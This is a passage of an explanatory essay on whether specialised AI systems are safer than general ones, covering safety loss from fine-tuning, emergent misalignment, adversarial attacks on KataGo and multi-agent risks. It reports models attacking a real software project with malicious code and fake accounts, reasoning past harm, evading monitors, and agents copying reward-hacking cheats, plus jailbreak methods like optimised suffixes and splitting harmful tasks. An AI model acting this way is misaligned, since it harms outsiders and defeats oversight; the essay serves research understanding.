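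Both pairs come from one developer, so their results may reflect one training recipe more than the effect of specialising. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no consistent effect. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. The medical model committed fewer ethical violations in seven of the 14 pairs. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The UltraMedical models and the larger MedGemma did better than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the smaller MedGemma did worse.

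Specialising also had limited room to make the models less safe. Most of the medical families in the study build on Llama, and Llama models already obeyed most harmful instructions, violating medical ethics in 81% of cases on average.

Paramkusham's results also depend on the starting point. He adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance, then sent each 200 plainly harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that the models did not refuse.

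| Model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing even before adaptation. Paramkusham also repeated each adaptation of the other two models with deliberately distorted data, and refusals became rarer in 11 of the 12 cases. The refusal rate fell by only 3.3 percentage points on average. After healthcare training, Gemma 2 2B failed to refuse nearly eight times as many harmful requests as before, but it still refused 88% of them.

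Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 10.2% of the requests after legal training, as the table shows. An earlier version of the same study gave the figure as 70% because its scoring program missed many refusals. The program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had begun to write them with a curly one.

These studies probably disagree partly because some used stronger attacks than others. Paramkusham made direct requests, whereas the attacker in *JMedEthicBench* had three turns to get the model to comply. Chhabra and colleagues tested Llama 2 specialists in medicine, law and finance with both direct requests and an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters. None of the specialists complied with any of 100 direct requests, but the automated attack succeeded 31% to 66% of the time. These rates cover only the specialists, so they don't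 show how much of the weakness came from specialising.

The comparisons are weaker for law and finance. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that breach professional codes of conduct, with each specialist tested only on requests from its own field. Two commercial generalists, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well, and several legal and financial specialists were the least safe. Asked how to leak a client's secrets to the press, the legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging apps. However, one financial specialist and one medical specialist did comparatively well. *TRIDENT* did not compare the specialists with their base models, so the results don't show whether specialising removed good safeguards or the models never had any. Small size can't fully explain the specialists' poor results, because Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter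 model trained specifically to reject harmful requests, came close to GPT-4o.

### Putting the refusals back

If fine-tuning leaves the machinery for refusing mostly intact, a developer may be able to strengthen its input without retraining the model. Chhabra and colleagues take the refusal direction *r* from the original general model and alter the specialist's weights so that, in the chosen layer,

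new output = old output + β*r*

The strength β is large when the layer's activity resembles its activity on harmful requests and close to zero otherwise, so the repair barely changes how the model handles a routine question about a dose. The table shows how often harmful requests or attacks succeeded before and after this repair.

| Specialist | Direct requests | Optimised-string attack | Harmful requests in its own field |
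|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17% → 7% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 7% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 72% → 7% |

Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points at most, and the specialist models' scores in their own fields changed little. But the legal and financial versions of Llama 2 remained easy to attack. The researchers chose the settings separately for each model, so the method may need some trial and error before it works on a new one.

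Three methods that use extra safety data worked less well for Paramkusham. One had no effect because the models learned almost nothing from it. Another, which merged a separately trained set of safety weights into the specialist, left refusals nearly unchanged and made Gemma 2 2B less truthful. The third mixed general "safety" conversations into the domain data, and the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose by a further 9.6 percentage points on average across Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Most of those conversations contained helpful answers, not refusals. When Paramkusham trained the original Gemma 2 2B on them alone, the share rose from 1.5% to 24.5%.

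Reminding a model to be responsible does not help much either. When Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in their study, the violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised the share of harmless instructions that the smaller MedGemma refused from 7% to 96%, which would make it useless for controlling a hospital robot.

The loss of refusals seems to be a common but avoidable fault in how developers specialise models. Some medical models came out safer than their general counterparts, and at least one repair works reasonably well. But developers have to look for the fault, and a hospital that checked only a model's clinical accuracy would miss it.

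### When bad behaviour spreads

Weaker refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave without such a request. In 2025, a team that included the AI safety researchers Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answering each with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%.

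The team called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples. They trained two control models for comparison. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its training examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

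The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and others in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

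In these experiments, health data caused mild misalignment when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and code did so when 75% of the examples were insecure. A careful developer of medical or financial specialists should have much less bad data than this. But Wang and colleagues saw changes inside the model when 5% of the data was bad, a level at which their tests detected no misbehaviour. Someone could also plant bad examples to sabotage a specialist.

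Training on good answers may not be entirely safe either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers people had posted to an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Wang and colleagues also saw some misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, but only while the model was slightly incoherent. This may be because human writing differs from a model's usual style, so training on it disturbs more of what the model learned earlier.

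### Explaining the spread

The leading explanation is that a language model learns in pre-training to imitate every kind of writer and character in its data, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice about cars can strengthen such a character, because this makes the model better at predicting the wrong answers. It can also strengthen the character's other habits, which then affect the model's behaviour on other subjects.

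Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on wrong answers, then raised or lowered each one. The most influential was a feature they call the "toxic persona", which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

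Betley's team had a related idea, that the intention implied by the data is what matters. Somebody who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike somebody who writes the same flaws for a class. This would explain why the classroom control seemed harmless.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget some of its safety training and return towards its behaviour after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found partial support for this, because questions that drew worse answers from the pre-trained model tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned one too, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.3. Forgetting can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

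Training may also produce a broadly bad model more easily than a narrowly bad one. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to teach a model risky financial advice without the broader misbehaviour, but none succeeded to a meaningful degree. The evidence for each of these accounts comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against one another.

All of these accounts depend on the underlying model being broad. A protein predictor has no villains in its training data and no trained refusals to lose, so flawed data should only make its predictions worse. None of these experiments tested a system trained solely on domain data. They are evidence against assuming that a fine-tuned generalist is safe because its job is narrow, but they are not evidence against systems whose competence is narrow.

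### How robust is the effect?

Some of the evidence depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist a second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment itself, so their result mainly casts doubt on how quickly and durably good data can reverse it. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated the effect in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code.

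Another worry is that researchers may mistake incompetence for malice, since a model that fine-tuning has damaged will give bad answers to all sorts of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked this by fine-tuning eight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, outside each dataset's own subject. For each kind they calculated

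shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The table compares each model's average shift with its change on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
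| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score, but four models misbehaved considerably more while losing little or no ability. Training on the same questions with good answers produced almost no shift, which is reassuring for anyone specialising a model on clean data.

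The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, were hardly affected, but developers may not have solved the problem. Gemma 4's score for deception shifted by 0.425, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual network. They also found that the eight questions most researchers use can miss a good deal of the effect. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of zero on those questions, even though it shifted the score for discrimination by 0.18.

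### A clean test result can mislead

Developers rarely train a model on bad data alone. They mix it with good data, usually without knowing the bad data is there, or add good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that the good data can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% harmless and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers changed the test prompt "I feel bored" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

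The effect was larger with code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But they gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22% and 31% of the time when told to format their answers as Python text. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. It cut GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction to 0.41%, though that was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

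Even the classroom control from the original study now looks less safe. GPT-4.1 trained on flawed code presented as teaching material behaved well on ordinary questions, but when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A harmless explanation in the training data may therefore limit the bad behaviour to similar situations without preventing it.

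A specialist's everyday prompts resemble its fine-tuning data, whereas a general assistant fairly rarely receives prompts that resemble one particular small part of its training data. If a bank fine-tuned a model on partly flawed financial advice, the model could get a perfect score on standard test questions about boredom and dinner parties and still misbehave with clients. To catch this, testers would have to ask the same kinds of question in the wording and format that the model receives in use. They would at least know which wording and format to try, whereas a generalist's misbehaviour could be triggered by cues from anything it has learned.

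## What harm can a specialist do on its own?

A system trained on only one task can still do serious damage if that task is dangerous, even though it has no learned refusals that could be removed and has not learned about villains it could imitate. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that "narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster". It predicts that the first society-wide harm from AI will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

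Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on generality, and one of its examples, GPT-4o's excessive flattery, comes from a general model. The article therefore makes a good case that a system can be dangerous without being general, which is a weaker claim than that specialists are as dangerous as generalists. How much narrowness helps depends on the kind of harm, and existing narrow systems provide some evidence about misuse and accidents.

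### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as protein sequences. They help researchers predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Laboratories use them to develop drugs, but someone could also use them to help make a biological weapon.

A specialist poses a different risk from a chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a policy roundtable where several participants worried that general models give many more people access to biological knowledge and help with problems. Others focused on specialised tools, which may let sophisticated actors do more. A design tool is of little use to someone without training or a laboratory, so fewer people could misuse it, but they might do more harm.

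RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools for dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of them were rated "Red", indicating high concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of these, or 8 of the 13, were fully open source. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

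The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 such tools had safeguards of any kind. One exception is AlphaProteo, a protein design system that Google DeepMind makes available only to selected researchers. Restricted access is one of the advantages of a collection of specialists, but many developers have already given it up by publishing their tools.

Narrow systems are also harder to safeguard by having them refuse harmful requests. A chatbot can refuse a request partly because of what the user says about it, but a design tool usually receives a technical specification with no stated purpose. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on other measures, such as limiting who can use a tool, keeping hazardous data out of its training or screening orders for genetic material.

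Researchers disagree about how urgent this risk is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that many studies of it were speculative or used weak methods, and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Both kinds of system have improved since then, but some of the criticism of the evidence still applies. RAND's ratings, for example, are judgements about what tools could enable, not measurements of harm. A more recent RAND report proposes nine strategies for reducing the risk. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report treats AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health authorities and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

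### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

A specialist can also fail badly at the one task it does well. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another network specifically to beat KataGo.

The attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker versions. It learned only from its own moves, so it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped the attacker predict replies, but they had no access to the network's weights. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

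The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The table shows the second attacker's results against the original KataGo, by the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

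| Positions examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no looking ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacking program took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

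### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The existing attacker soon lost almost every game. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of its games against the updated program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other repairs. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They chose a transformer because KataGo's original network mainly processed local patterns and might have had trouble with a ring that crossed the board. They then trained a new attacker against each program.

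| Repair | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice on hand-picked positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The repairs gave some protection. The program trained for nine rounds rarely lost to attackers it had already met, and one newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't need a ring. It made a December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

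A later design that combines the two types of network looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) reports that it cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, that estimate comes from 24 existing games, and the earlier repairs had also looked good against old attacks. KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that there are fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is encouraging, but it concerns ordinary play rather than deliberate attacks.

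In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the repair experiments, Wu suggested that KataGo gets too little practice to learn rings of this kind well, because they are rare when it plays itself and come in an enormous number of variations. What it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them. KataGo also can't be taught the defence through a short explanation, as a beginner can.

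These results weaken the argument that narrow systems are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting these flaws. Millions of successful games provide little evidence about positions that rarely occur in them, and an opponent can create those positions on purpose. A narrow task and superhuman average performance are therefore not enough to make a system reliable. The results don't favor generalists, though, because language models also fail under attack.

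### Harm that the task leaves out

KataGo's blunders were failures at its own task. A system can also hurt people while doing its task exactly as specified, because the specification doesn't take them into account. The selling program involved in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a simple example. It was ordinary automation, not a trained neural network, but a trained system with the same objective could have the same fault.

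That afternoon, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program followed this rule:

target sales = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule ignored both the price and how long the sale should take. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the rule would raise sales from 900 to 9,000, even if the increase was a sign of panic. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but on that day much of the trading came from fast-trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200.

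The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours. The futures fell about 3% in four minutes, and the disruption spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The company that ran the futures market disputed how much of the fall the program had caused, and other traders' programs certainly contributed. But the program kept selling as prices collapsed because its rule didn't require it to stop.

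Pricing software can do slower and less visible harm. In a 2020 working paper on German petrol stations, the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu estimated that adopting such software raised profit margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it but did not change if only one did. The higher margins benefited the stations at the expense of drivers, whose interests were not part of the software's objective. The two-station result suggests that the harm came from how the systems responded to each other.

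Designers can add the missing consideration once they think of it. A minimum price, for example, would have made the selling program stop. But they have to foresee each harm, and someone has to do this for every system in a collection of specialists.

### Would a broader system notice?

A generalist might need less foresight from its designers. It has learned about market panics, poisonings and frauds, even if its current task doesn't mention them. If the fund manager had given a general agent the same order and access to the news, the agent might have recognised that the market was in trouble and asked whether to continue. A general model might also treat a biological request as suspicious because of its context. This is probably the best safety argument for breadth, since the situations specialists handle worst are often ones their designers did not anticipate.

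However, a model that can recognise harm may still cause it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of several models, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), states that no real-world harm resulted.

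In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack to find out whether the model had simply misunderstood the situation. They took the model's summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

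With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task, because all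 the clearly invalid reasons they found supported continuing the attack.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
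| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Five of the eight models held back mainly because the attack would be harmful or out of scope, so breadth does seem to help some of the time. GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring, because it mostly cited practical obstacles and might attack if the job were easier. The newer Anthropic models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may overstate how often it would really attack, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

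The generalist's breadth gave it the knowledge to recognise the harm, but also the skills to carry out the original attack, which involved opening fake accounts and putting pressure on a maintainer. A program that only searched code for security flaws could not have done those things, nor could it have judged whether the attack was wrong.

Mythos 5 gave better answers than its actions suggested, which is some reason to have a separate model, such as Scientist AI, check an agent's actions. The separate model would need to examine the evidence itself. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the agent's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

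### Which harms narrowness reduces

Narrowness helps most when the harm requires skills outside the task. A Go program with a blind spot loses a game, but it cannot deceive its operators or hack another computer. Narrowness also prevents misuse in other fields. For example, nobody can use a weather model to write a fraudulent email.

Narrowness offers little protection against misuse within the specialist's own field, and a specialist that cannot judge a user's purpose may be easier to misuse than a generalist that sometimes refuses. Narrowness also does not prevent failures in rare situations or harms that the specialist's objective leaves out. How serious these failures and harms become depends largely on what the specialist controls.

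Some of the protection therefore has to come from outside the system. In the flash crash, an automatic safeguard in the futures market stopped trading for five seconds when prices were about to fall too far too fast. Prices stabilised soon after trading resumed, although the selling program was still running. The safeguard was as narrow as the program, but it responded to falling prices, which the program did not take into account.

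## What happens when many specialists work together?

The flash crash involved many narrow programs, and it got worse because they reacted to one another. Specialists built to replace a generalist would be connected much more closely, because they would have to pass work to one another. Together they might be able to do things that none of them can do alone, including things their owners used specialists to prevent.

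### General ability without a general system

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the extreme version of this possibility patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a network of limited agents with complementary skills, not as one very capable model. Drexler's services would also have been generally intelligent as a whole, but he described an arrangement that people would build deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about one that forms by accident, as companies connect agents for ordinary commercial reasons and nobody notices what the network can now do.

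Businesses have commercial reasons to use specialised AI. A leading general model is too expensive for most jobs, so they often pick a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the leading models become cheap, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. The software around a model can also make it more specialised. For example, scaffolding that makes an agent work through tax returns in a fixed order may make it worse at other jobs. Once many such agents exist, it becomes worthwhile to develop software that finds the right one for each task.

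Agents also need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. As long as connecting an agent takes a lot of money and effort, the network stays sparse. If connecting one takes almost no money or effort, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

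Their example is a financial analysis report that no single agent in the group can produce:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and assigns the parts.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D runs code on those figures, using the market news as context, to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

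Producing one report is a long way from general ability, but the same agents can work on other jobs. B and C could collect clinical trials instead of company filings, and D could analyse the results. Each new agent therefore adds its own skill and every job that skill makes possible when combined with the others. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could emerge gradually in this way, or suddenly if someone introduced an orchestrator that made better use of agents already connected. A network might not need an orchestrator, since agents could find one another in a directory and buy the skills they lack. They could also pay people for small tasks while still setting the objectives themselves.

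Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts, the best team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

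The last finding is a reason to doubt that networks will overtake single models as the models improve. However, Kim and colleagues built their teams from general models, which probably have less to gain from one another than specialists with different skills would. The safety problem also doesn't depend on whether networks or single general systems come first, because specialists could combine their skills in either case.

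### Borrowed skills

The argument from missing skills holds only if a specialist can't get what it lacks from elsewhere, and in a network it may be able to. A programming specialist that has never learned to persuade anyone could send a request to a system that writes advertisements, and a system with no access to money could send one to a system that pays invoices. The protection then depends on which other systems a specialist can reach as well as on its own skills.

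Experiments on misuse suggest that combining systems can get around their individual limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones and others in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for models working alone. It also cites work by Kothamasu and others, who divided harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session. The refusal rate was 88.3% to 96.4% for whole tasks and 5.5% to 16.6% for divided ones.

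The researchers arranged the combinations in these experiments, so the results don't show that agents would pool their skills without being asked. But the results are still worrying for a collection of specialists, which normally divides the work among its members. Each specialist sees only its own part of a job, so even one that could recognise a harmful plan might never see enough of it to refuse.

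### Testing the parts does not test the whole

Franco and Gershenson also prove that a group can be unsafe even if every member is safe alone. Their example uses only two agents. One sends a number, say 7, and then stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7 and otherwise does nothing. Tested alone, the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message, so both pass. When the two are connected, the receiver gets the 7 and runs the dangerous program. If the sender sent an 8 instead, the pair would be safe. So no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one.

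A cautious tester could still catch the receiver by sending it many different numbers, and then ban it from every group. This is easy if the messages are numbers from 1 to 10, but much harder if they are paragraphs of English. The proof shows that combining safe systems does not always produce a safe group, but it does not establish how often real pairs are unsafe.

Monitoring each agent separately has a similar weakness. Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can carry out a dangerous computation in two pieces, neither of which is the whole program. A separate monitor on each agent would let both pieces through, even if it could detect the complete program perfectly. A single monitor covering both agents could put the pieces together, but agents that belong to different companies may not share one.

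The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. A set of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 50 specialists in the earlier cost example would form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. Each group of four can work in 24 different orders. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that, with one small Llama model, reordering the same agents changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points.

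An owner would not have to test every combination of specialists, because most have no reason to communicate and the owner can block unneeded connections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and deployers to test the connected system even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. It also warns about shared components. If all 50 specialists came from the same base model, a flaw in that model could affect many of them at once, and a specialist assigned to check another's work might miss the errors it would have made itself.

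### Cheating that spreads

Connecting agents can change how they behave as well as what they can do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this through 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly built on six commercial models. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as honest if it submitted a correct program or reported the fault, and as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

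When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to teamwork. The sentence stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

After that, the teammates' example strongly affected whether an agent cheated. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and the table shows the share of agents that cheated.

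| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the model.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabeled, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

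Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six others, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12%. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread from a planted agent.

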